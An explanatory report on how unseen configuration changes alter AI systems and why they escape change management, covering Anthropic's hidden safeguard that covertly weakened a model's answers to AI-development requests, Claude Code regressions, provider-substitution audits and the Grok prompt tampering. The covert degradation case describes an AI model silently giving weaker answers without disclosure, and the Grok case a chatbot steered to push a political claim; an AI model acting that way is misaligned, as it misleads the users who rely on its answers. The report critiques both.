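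Anthropic estimated in the system card that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have a large share of their own traffic affected. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. If each sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%.

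Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, although it was unsure how severe that risk was. It explained why it had kept the restriction secret only when it ended the secrecy, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, which takes time. With an invisible one, Anthropic could target requests more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

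Objections began within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

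Howard's objection would apply equally to a visible safeguard, while Lambert's is mainly about secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate, even if part of the motive was commercial, but called Anthropic's handling of it a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, by Mowshowitz's count. It apologised, announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and published a revised system card on June 11. API developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely, but it kept it. It has since given Opus 5.5 similar classifiers.

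The revised system card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in Mythos 5. The version Anthropic launched did not increase those signs of distress. The prototypes are still a reason for caution, because they show that weakening a model for one purpose can disrupt it in ways its developers didn't intend.

### Does the risk of misuse justify hiding a safeguard?

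Anthropic's argument deserves serious consideration because misusers who see a notice know that their attempt failed and can try again. To stop these repeated attempts, the vendor may have to flag many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 1,000 harmless requests in a million, while a hidden one that stops misuse equally well wrongly flags only 50. With the hidden safeguard, 950 fewer harmless requests per million would get a weaker answer.

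But the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. After a visible fallback, a user knows to treat the answer with care, and can rephrase the request or use another product. A user who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it, and an agent may write it into a program and base its next 50 steps on it. In this example, the hidden safeguard does more harm overall if each of its errors is more than 20 times as harmful as a visible one. If a visible error wastes five minutes, that threshold is 100 minutes, and a researcher could easily lose more time than that to a training run with a subtle fault.

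Hiding the safeguard also makes its errors harder to find. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly flagged requests so that it can narrow its classifiers, but users can't report flags they don't know about. With a hidden safeguard, only Anthropic could have checked the claim that the false-positive rate was low.

Secrecy also probably would not have fooled the people it was meant to fool. An organisation that can train a frontier model has its own benchmarks and access to competing models, so it would have a good chance of noticing weak answers. A student or a small company would have less chance. Anthropic had also described the safeguard in a public document, so a careful misuser could have known about it. Because Anthropic announced the safeguard without notifying the individual users affected, anyone doing related work had a reason to doubt Fable 5's answers, including the many people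 whose requests it would never have touched.

Anthropic's handling of biology is further evidence against the argument that the risk of helping misusers justified secrecy. That argument should be strongest where misuse could kill many people, yet Anthropic used visible fallbacks for biology and at first accepted a very broad classifier. It may have chosen differently for AI development because a similarly broad classifier would have interrupted a lot of ordinary programming, but that is a reason of convenience rather than safety. The visible version has also proved workable. As of September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier language model development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It gave no numbers, so the hidden version might still have made fewer errors, but the main drawback of visibility seems to have been lost time rather than a lasting loss of accuracy.

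A vendor can keep a classifier's exact boundary secret, or review suspicious accounts unannounced, without misleading anyone about an answer. Secretly weakening answers is harder to defend. It might be justified briefly against a serious attack already under way, if a refusal would alert the attacker and someone independent reviewed the decision afterwards. Fable 5 was not such a case, because Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy was to release the model quickly as well as safely. It could have released the model a little later or accepted more false positives at the start.

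## What makes a configuration change hard to see

A configuration change is visible to someone if they can learn about it from information they have or could get with reasonable effort. They might learn that a setting changed, what its value is now, or how the new value affects the agent, and they can know one of these without the others. For example, Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden safeguard in a public document, but users could not have told whether it was active on their own requests.

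What people can see also depends on their role. Suppose an engineer at an online shop uses the hosting console to cut the time an AI support agent waits for an order lookup from 30 seconds to 10. When a lookup takes longer than 10 seconds, the agent now tells the customer that the order doesn't exist.

| Observer | That the setting changed | Its current value | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the change | Yes | Yes | Only if they test slow lookups |
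| Code reviewer | No, because no code changed | No | No |
| Operator | If the console keeps a history | Yes, if they look | A small rise in failed lookups |
| Customer | No | No | One wrong answer |
| Outside auditor | No | No | Odd answers in a test, with no known cause |

The customer in this example sees the harm but has never heard of the timeout, and the engineer who knows about the timeout expects it to work. Even though nobody is hiding anything, the shop will find the cause only if someone connects the harm to the timeout.

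### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

For several weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 23, traced the complaints to three changes:

| Dates in force | Change | Purpose | Problem | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
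| March 26 to April 10 | Claude Code cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Cheaper, faster resumption | It kept clearing reasoning on every later turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to April 20 | The system prompt gained a limit on the length of replies | Less text | Coding quality fell | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic shipped some of these changes as code in new versions of Claude Code. To users, they looked much like configuration changes, because each one altered what Claude Code sent with its requests without changing the model's weights. Customers who called the API directly were unaffected.

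Anthropic told users about the new default effort in a dialog that explained the reason, and later added startup notices and a selector that showed the current level. Most users stayed on medium anyway. Anyone who read the screen could see the change and the new value, but not the effect, because a user who gets a weak answer at medium effort cannot see the answer that high effort would have produced. Users may have stayed on the default because they liked it, ignored the notice or underestimated the loss in quality, and Anthropic's account does not show which. Users who complained said they would rather start with high effort and lower it for simple tasks, so Anthropic reversed the change.

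The second change contained a programming error, which worked like this:

1. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit.
2. The server also keeps a processed copy of the conversation in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. It discards that copy after a period of inactivity.
3. A user who returns after an hour has to pay to process the conversation again in any case. Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning once at that point, to make the conversation shorter.
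4. Because of the error, Claude Code repeated the instruction to clear reasoning with every request for the rest of the session. The model could see only its most recent block of reasoning.
5. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Clearing the reasoning also meant that later requests no longer matched the cached copy, and Anthropic believes this led to seemingly unrelated complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

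### Why the changes looked like one broad decline

Each change affected different people at different times. A developer who had chosen high effort herself and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. A colleague who used the default and left sessions idle for long periods could have had both of the earlier problems at once from March 26 to April 7. None of the three changes was in effect between April 10 and April 16, so he might have seen the agent recover and then get worse again. Together, their reports would suggest a general, erratic decline rather than three separate causes.

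Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many staff were using a version for testing new features instead of the exact public one. The reasoning error had also passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and a period of internal use. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, a condition easily left out of a test.

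Two unrelated experiments made the error harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer to see whether a model could have caught the mistake. Opus 4.7 found it when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. A good enough reviewer with enough context could therefore find the cause in the code. However, Anthropic chose this code because it knew the code contained an error, and it did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

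Anthropic had tested the instruction limiting reply length internally for several weeks and measured no harm. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt.

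### How many tasks it takes to notice

A drop of that size is hard to measure. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, and a team compares a sample of tasks from before the change with a sample from after it. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its statistical power). The number of tasks it needs in each sample is approximately

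n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.67, this comes to 7.84 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 tasks per sample. A developer who gives the agent ten tasks a day would need a year of results from before the change and another year from after it. An evaluation with 500 tasks per sample would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the fall.

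A change is much harder to detect if it affects only some of the traffic. If the same 3-point fall occurs in a fifth of tasks, the overall rate drops by only 0.6 points, to 69.4%. The difference is squared in the formula, so detecting a fall one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many tasks, or roughly 92,000 per sample. A service that records the outcome of 2,000 tasks a day would need 46 days to collect each sample, while the reasoning error in Claude Code was live for 15 days.

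A team that looked only at the affected sessions would again need about 3,750 tasks per sample, but it would first have to suspect that idle time mattered. The formula also holds only if users bring the same mix of tasks before and after the change. If they start a harder project in the same week, more data will not separate the project's effect from that of the configuration change.

Evaluations have an advantage over live traffic because a team can run the same tasks under both settings. If the agent almost always solves or almost always fails most tasks, the results of the two runs will differ on few of them. If they differ on 10% of tasks, about 870 tasks would be enough to detect the 3-point fall. But if the agent has roughly a 70% chance of solving each task, the results will differ on about 43% of tasks by luck alone, and using the same tasks doesn't reduce the number needed.

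Running more evaluations catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent evaluations at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of showing at least one significant drop or gain. Anthropic did not publish how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks the 3% drop was based on, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence was. Acting on it was still sensible, because removing two sentences from a prompt has little downside.

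### Testing a model from outside

A customer who suspects that a provider has switched models can run a black-box audit by sending test requests and examining only the responses. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several methods on open models, because they could run a genuine copy of each for comparison. They looked especially at quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run.

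Most methods did badly. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although the same approach had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. Another test, which measured how different two collections of answers were, flagged a difference about as often as it would by chance when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model. Asking a model to identify itself did not reliably reveal its size or precision, and a system prompt could make it give another model's name.

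Undisclosed settings also made test results hard to interpret. A low benchmark score could mean that the provider had substituted a cheaper model, or only that it was using a higher temperature than the auditor assumed. Even with greedy decoding, the answers from commercial services over 100 prompts never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software.

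Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, introduced a method called IRIS that asks a model for random numbers or strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases, which serve as a fingerprint. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute. It counts answers that look unusual for the advertised model and calculates

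share = (f − a) / (q − a),

where f is the rate of unusual answers in the audit, a is the rate for the genuine model and q is the rate for the substitute. If those rates are 14%, 2% and 42%, the substitute handled 12/40, or 30%, of the requests. At that share, IRIS detected substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. These figures leave out pairs of models whose answers were too similar to separate.

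IRIS also compared providers offering the same model, and flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in quantization and in the low-level code that runs the model. A flag may therefore be right that two services differ but still be poor evidence that either is cheating.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackled this problem directly. They treat an honest provider as one that serves the advertised model under any of a range of legitimate settings. Their audit runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer is, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each answer gets the score

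z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation.

The audit then picks the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This cancels out shifts that affect every answer, such as a higher temperature. Answers from another model tend to stand out individually, so the audit counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest providers under 16 to 19 configurations and found, for each configuration, the count that an honest provider would exceed in only 5% of audits. They used the highest of these counts, which was 7 out of 200 for short answers from Qwen3.8-27B.

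They tested the method on 26 ordinary services offering that model or Gemma-4-31B-it. For each service, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three cases, it almost never detected an older release of Qwen in long answers from the developer's own platform.

The results depended heavily on which settings the pool of legitimate configurations contained. Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in an answer. When Mei and colleagues removed such penalties from the pool, the audit flagged the developer's own service 26.9% of the time on short answers. With the penalties included, it flagged no ordinary Qwen service more than 3.5% of the time. The audit flagged another provider 79% of the time on short answers and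 99% on long ones, although that provider openly documents that it adds its own system prompt.

An auditor can avoid accusing honest providers by accepting a wider range of settings, but the audit will then miss changes within that range. *API-TAIL* is designed to ignore temperature changes. Zhang, Zhang and Qin leave temperature and reasoning effort out of their audit because changing them brings no extra profit to a provider that bills by the token. This exclusion makes sense for detecting fraud but is less helpful to someone who runs an agent, because a change in effort can alter what the agent does even if the right model is answering.

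These audits also need a trusted source of genuine answers. For a closed model, that source is normally the vendor. A customer could check a reseller against the vendor, but if the vendor changed the model for everyone, the customer could compare it only with answers saved earlier.

Hardware could provide stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues describe processors with a protected area that can certify which software and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this protection reduced throughput by less than 3%. Providers would have to adopt these processors, and customers would have to trust the manufacturer. The certificate would reveal a changed setting only if it covered settings as well as weights.

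### Settings mistaken for traits of a model

Researchers face the same problem when they compare agents, because a difference in settings can look like a difference between models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench, which tests how well agents handle a stream of tasks on one shared machine. When the agents worked on each task in a set separately, GLM-5.3 scored 74.9% and Kimi K3 scored 74.3%. When the tasks arrived as a stream, GLM-5.3 scored 53.9% and Kimi K3 scored 68.1%.

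The 14-point gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is a result about two combinations of model and harness, so it does not by itself show that Kimi K3 is better at managing its work. GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code with web search and web fetching switched off and effort set to high, while Kimi K3 ran in Kimi Code with the web tools available and no effort setting. Zhu and colleagues disclose these differences and describe the one in web access as "not a property of the models".

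The same experiment offers a better comparison between models, because Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all ran in the same version of Claude Code with the same effort, permissions and tools. When the same tasks arrived as a stream, Opus 5 lost 1.8 points, GLM-5.3 lost 21.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 25.1. The model is a much more likely cause of the difference here, but not the only possible one, because the cap on output length still varied and Anthropic tunes Claude Code for its own models before each release.

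Some of the settings that mattered in AOS-Bench were hard to determine even from the configuration files. DeepSeek's configuration specified a cap of 393,216 output tokens, three times what the gateway between the harness and the model allowed, so nobody knows what cap applied. For the longer workloads, the agent's time limit was 12 hours, but runs stopped after four because a separate request timeout took effect first.

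In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) studied agents that decide whether to answer when someone challenges a forum post. In a forum about building computers, Claude Code declined to answer 32% of challenges when the model setting was the alias "opus", which then meant Opus 4.6, and 7% when the setting was fixed to Opus 4.7. In their introduction, they attribute the 25-point gap to a silent change of model version.

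The researchers' own breakdown attributes about 2.5 points of the gap to the model version, 10 to Claude Code's default system prompt and 12.5 to the rest of the harness. They acknowledge in their results section that most of the gap did not come from the model. The breakdown is rough because it rests on 40 challenges per condition, which leaves each rate uncertain by about 15 points either way. The overall gap is probably real, but the data can't establish how much each part contributed. In some of the other communities they tested, the gap was close to zero.

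In other cases, the model version can matter a great deal. When Zhang, Chu and Krishnan called OpenAI's models directly, with no agent harness and no instruction about whether to reply, GPT-5.5 declined 40.5% of challenges and GPT-5.4 declined 12.6%. The prompt can matter even more, since changing only the community's name in the prompt moved Claude's rate from 42.7% to 97.7%.

They also revisit an earlier finding that agents decline more often when a challenge is public than when it is hidden. All the closed models they tested did this and none of the open ones did, so they suggest that the pattern depends on whether a model's weights are public. But model size could also explain the difference, since the open models had 7 to 20 billion parameters and they estimate that the Claude models have well over 200 billion. The prompt for a hidden challenge also left out the text of the challenge,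 so the models may have been reacting to missing information rather than to privacy.

Zhang, Chu and Krishnan almost mistook rate-limit errors for decisions by the model. They had started more than four Claude Code jobs at a time, which triggered the service's rate limits. Their software recorded the resulting errors as "no response", the label it also used when an agent chose not to reply. In two communities, 82% of the results appeared to be errors of this kind. When the researchers reran the jobs one or two at a time, the error rate fell below 2%.

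## Why configuration changes skip change management

Change management is the process by which people propose, assess, approve, record and, if need be, reverse a change to a running system. Teams that apply it rigorously to code often leave out settings, even those that affect behaviour just as much. Detecting a bad setting after it takes effect can require thousands of tasks, so examining the change beforehand usually takes less work.

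In the earlier example, an online shop's engineer wants its support agent to wait 10 seconds for an order lookup instead of 30. In the first case, the 30 is a constant in the source code.

1. The engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge an edit into the shared code, and explains that customers are waiting too long.
2. Automated tests run. One simulates a 20-second lookup and fails, because the agent tells the customer that the order doesn't exist.
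3. The engineer corrects the agent's reply, and a colleague reads the revised change and approves it. The repository refuses changes without a second person's approval, so this step is a review gate.
4. The version history records the old value, the new value, the reason and both names.
5. The deployment system applies the change to 5% of conversations, and widens it only if the share of wrong replies stays acceptable. This is a staged rollout.
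6. If wrong replies increase, the system restores the previous version.

Now suppose the 30 is a setting in the hosting console. The engineer replaces it with 10 and clicks "Save".

| Step | What happens to it in the console |
|---|---|
| Proposal with a reason | Disappears, because the form has no field for a reason |
| Tests | Disappear, because they run only when code changes |
| Second person's approval | Disappears, because anyone with edit rights can save |
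| Record | Shrinks to a name, a time and a value, if the console keeps a log |
| Staged rollout | Disappears, because the value applies to every conversation |
| Reversal | Remains, but someone has to notice the problem and know the old value |

The engineer makes the same edit to the timeout in code or in the console, but the console edit reaches customers with the wrong reply still in place. Settings don't have to work this way, since a console could require a reason and a second approver. The process for code can also fail. Without a test for slow lookups, the colleague would have had to think of the problem unprompted.

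### What the formal rules require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to follow and some companies adopt voluntarily. Under CM-3, its control on change, an organisation must decide which types of change to control, review and approve those changes with security and privacy in mind, and keep records of them (CSF Tools, *CM-3*). NIST's discussion of the control includes "configuration settings for system components", as well as unscheduled and unauthorised changes (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *NIST 800-53 CM-3*).

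A related control, CM-5, requires organisations to restrict who can make changes. Another, CM-6, requires them to document approved settings, approve exceptions and monitor changes. NIST also has a guide to the subject, SP 800-128, first published in 2011. The updated edition, *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019), describes how to manage and monitor configurations for adequate security without getting in the way of the organisation's work.

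The rules therefore already cover settings, and the gap is mostly in how organisations apply them. But CM-3 leaves some room for the gap by letting each organisation decide which types of change to control. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, which applies the controls to cloud services for the US government, keeps that wording. A company could choose to control code releases but not feature flags, although CM-6 would still require it to monitor changes to settings.

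CSF Tools' *CM* lists CM-3, the control for configuration changes, as a minimum requirement only for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, so an organisation can run a low-impact system without it. An enhancement to CM-3 covers software that blocks unapproved changes, and myctrl.tools' *CM Configuration Management* lists that enhancement as a requirement only for high-impact systems. In the older wording in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, automated mechanisms "inhibit change until necessary approvals are received". On a moderate-impact system, a written policy can therefore require approval even though the console accepts changes without it.

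### Settings let people act fast in an emergency

One argument for letting configuration changes skip review is speed, which is also the main argument for making a safety switch a flag. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan written after the company's outages in November and December 2025, describes how Cloudflare released new software to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, with a deployment system that could withdraw it automatically. Configuration changes had none of these safeguards and reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare calls that speed "a feature" because it lets staff respond quickly across the whole network.

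Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes what happened when a faulty configuration file spread just as quickly. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a request comes from a bot, and the model depends on this file to list the traits, called features, that it checks.

1. A database query generated the file every five minutes. Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network, because people who run bots change their tactics quickly.
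2. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions. The query did not specify which database to read, so it began returning duplicate rows.
3. The file normally listed about 60 features. It now listed more than 200, the most that the software on Cloudflare's servers could accept.
4. On servers with the newer version of that software, the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

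The first errors reached Cloudflare's customers by 11:28, and most traffic had recovered by 14:30. Cloudflare's servers did not validate the company's own file as strictly as they would have validated a customer's input, and the company did not test the file on a few servers before sending it to the rest.

Cloudflare was rolling out the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff at first suspected an attack. A staged rollout helps only if someone is measuring the thing that breaks, and here the damage appeared in a different system from the one engineers were changing.

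The best objection to the emergency argument comes from Cloudflare, which concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". The timings support that view, because staff spent most of the outage finding the cause. They did not focus on restoring the file until 13:37, and once they had tested a good version at 14:24, they needed only about six minutes to deploy it everywhere.

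Speed matters when staff already know which value to restore. On December 5, Cloudflare's revert took about one minute of a 25-minute outage. If the revert had taken ten minutes longer, the outage would have lasted 40% longer. This is a good reason to allow an instant return to a value that has already worked, but a much weaker reason to send a new value everywhere at once, because nobody yet knows whether it works.

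Change management can also handle emergencies. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-128 SecCM-CHANGE-7*, a third-party summary of NIST's guide, describes an expedited process in which an urgent change can be made before the usual board reviews it. Staff must then document the change, analyse its effect on security and get the board's approval within a set time. The shop's engineer had no emergency, and the console would not have required a later review.

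### A value looks harmless beside new logic

Reviewers expect mistakes in 200 lines of new code. When the change is only a new number, an empty field or a switch set to "off", they have much less to examine and can easily assume that the code already handles every value it might receive.

Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 shows how that assumption can fail. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report, which Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, also reproduced on its status page. The failure began in Service Control, which checks requests against policies such as usage quotas. Google had released new code for it region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world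 within seconds. The new code had no error handling for blank fields, so it crashed repeatedly in every region.

The regional rollout had therefore exposed the program to real traffic without ever running the code that failed. The value that activated that code then reached every region at once. Google said the code lacked error handling and a feature flag. It would have turned the flag on gradually, starting with internal projects, and believes this would have caught the fault in staging, before it affected customers. Rolling out the policy data in stages would also have limited the damage.

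The same thing could happen to an agent. A new harness version might include a faulty permission mode that nobody has selected yet. The release would look healthy on every machine until an administrator selected that mode for the whole company.

Cloudflare's outage on December 5 offers a closer comparison because the team made two changes in quick succession. The first was the security fix, which increased the amount of each request the firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte and went out gradually. The outage began when the team then turned off an internal testing tool through the global configuration system, which has no staged rollout. According to Cloudflare, the team did so because nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customer traffic. Cloudflare doesn't say whether the team could have turned the tool off gradually, so the choice may have depended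 on the available systems as much as on how risky the change looked.

Most changes to values are harmless, and a second person might have approved these two as well. A careful reader could have questioned Google's blank fields, but Cloudflare's instruction to turn off the testing tool contained no visible mistake, because the fault was in code the company had been running for years. Of the two missing checks, a staged rollout would have been more useful to both companies than another person's approval.

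That conclusion applies less well to agents. Cloudflare declared an incident three minutes after the December change because crashed servers return error codes, which triggered automated alerts. But an agent that tells customers their orders don't exist returns a normal reply. If a setting lowers an agent's success rate by three points, a rollout to 5% of traffic might end long before anyone could measure the difference. Human review is probably worth more for an agent's settings than for a network's, because a colleague could find the problem in a minute by asking what the agent will tell the customer once ten seconds have passed.

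### Many small changes are approved in advance as a class

Some types of change, such as restarting a server or switching off a misbehaving rule, go through change management only once. After the organisation approves the type, staff can make such changes without asking again.

Cloudflare followed this approach on December 5, when its team used the written procedure for its emergency switch. But the procedure covered more kinds of changes than Cloudflare had experience with, and no check flagged that the switch had never been used on this kind of rule.

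The bot-detection file of November 18 shows why organisations approve classes of changes rather than each change. A new file every five minutes means 288 files a day, which no one could usefully read. Reviewing the changes that people make by hand takes less time, but still a considerable amount. Suppose a team makes 2,000 small changes a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage. At ten minutes per review, checking them all would take 333 hours a year and prevent one outage if reviewers caught half of the bad changes. That would be well worth the time for a bank's payment system, but probably not for an internal chatbot.

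The objection to this explanation is that advance approval can itself be good change management. That depends mainly on whether anything checks that a change still belongs to the approved class. Software can often do this easily. A check that counted the features in each file before sending it out would have stopped the November file, with almost no overhead for the other 287 files that day.

Class approval also lets small changes add up to a large one. Suppose a company lets staff raise an agent's spending limit by up to 10% without review. After eight 10% increases, the limit is about 2.14 times the original (1.1^8). Each increase was within the rule, but nobody has approved doubling the limit. Measuring each change against the last reviewed value, instead of the current one, would prevent this.

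### Review tools are attached to repositories and deployments

Automated tests run when someone edits a repository, and deployment gates apply when someone releases software, so saving a value in a console triggers neither. At Cloudflare, each team that owned a service had to define how to roll out a release, how to tell whether it had succeeded, and what to do if it failed. Configuration changes went through a separate system, Quicksilver, without those steps. Cloudflare needed a company-wide project to extend them to configuration, which its *Code Orange* (2026) reported as complete in May 2026.

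If the location of the tools fully explained why configuration changes skip change management, settings stored in a repository would get the same care as code. Agents' instruction files are a way to test this, because many of them are stored in repositories beside the code. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) found 6,145 agent configuration files in 10,008 public GitHub repositories and compared them with GitHub Actions workflows, the files that tell GitHub when to run tasks such as tests and deployments.

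| | Agent configuration files | GitHub Actions workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 6,145 | 24,436 |
| Share with exactly one commit | 58% | 14% |
| Median age | 4 months | 17 months |
| Median commits per month | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Median commits per month, files created since January 2024 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Madatha acknowledges that much of the difference in the second row comes from age, since a four-month-old file has had little time to change. Dividing commits by age narrows the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Restricting the comparison to files created since January 2024 only partly corrects for age, because the workflows in that group are still twice as old, with a median age of eight months.

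The monthly rate also counts the commit that created the file, so a file that is two and a half months old and has never been edited has a rate of 0.4. Since 58% of the agent files have no later commits, their median number of revisions is zero. Most workflows have at least one revision, so the gap in actual maintenance could be wider than the rates of 0.4 and 0.6 suggest.

Madatha calls the findings on revision "indicative" rather than definitive, and warns that they don't show weak governance causes incidents. The search selected repositories that contained configuration files, so the results don't describe GitHub as a whole. Madatha, the study's only author, also proposes a tool to manage such files, and so has an interest in finding them neglected. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because the 6,145 files come from only 846 repositories and 5,441 of the files are for Claude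 Code. A project that copied in a bundle of ready-made instructions could add dozens of single-commit files.

The study's main result is that 10.1% of files were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, after an adjustment for forks (copies of a whole repository). Madatha presents this as evidence that developers pass agent configurations around without tracking where they came from. But the percentage covers all 30,581 files, about 80% of which are workflows. Copying is common across the whole set, but the rate among agent files could be anywhere from zero to about 50%, depending on how many of the 3,075 duplicates are workflows.

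Commit counts measure maintenance rather than review, since a team could edit a file 50 times without anyone checking the changes. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring review. It examined one AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file from each of 100 popular repositories and found 383 pull requests linked to changes in those files. Only 17 (4.4%) contained a substantive discussion of the file between people, and two of those discussions concerned a problem with the configuration.

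Reviewers may have read many of the other changes carefully and approved them without comment. The researchers did not count discussions of ordinary code in the same projects, so the 4.4% has no baseline. Still, the figure suggests that putting a setting in a repository does not guarantee that anyone will discuss it. The researchers also describe a common mistake they call "init fossilization", in which an agent generates its own instruction file with a setup command and nobody reviews or updates the file afterwards, even though the review tools are available.

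### Operations or product staff own the settings

Developers usually ask for review out of habit, but the people who adjust a rate limit or rewrite a system prompt may work in operations, product or customer support, which may have a different review process or none. People outside development are more likely to edit prompts because prompts are written in ordinary prose and changing them requires no programming.

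xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had two prompt changes in early 2025 that bear on this. In February, someone added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin told users that an employee had made the change because they "thought would help", without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. Users noticed the instruction because xAI let them read Grok's system prompt, and the company then removed it.

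On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI had reversed the change by the time it published the statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

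The approval step failed at xAI in May, whereas Google and Cloudflare mainly lacked validation and staged rollouts. xAI said that it already had a review process for prompts and that someone changed the live bot's prompt without going through it. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not explain who made the change or how it got past review. Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but this is not independent evidence, because a language model has no inside information about who edited its prompt.

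The xAI cases also weaken the explanation based on ownership. Neither account establishes that the person worked outside engineering, and in May the company already expected prompt changes to go through code review. It mattered more that the person could change the live prompt without approval than which department they worked in. Unless access is restricted, a review process depends on everyone choosing to use it. CM-5 addresses this by restricting who can make changes, and CM-3's enhancement for high-impact systems would have software block a change until it has the required approvals.

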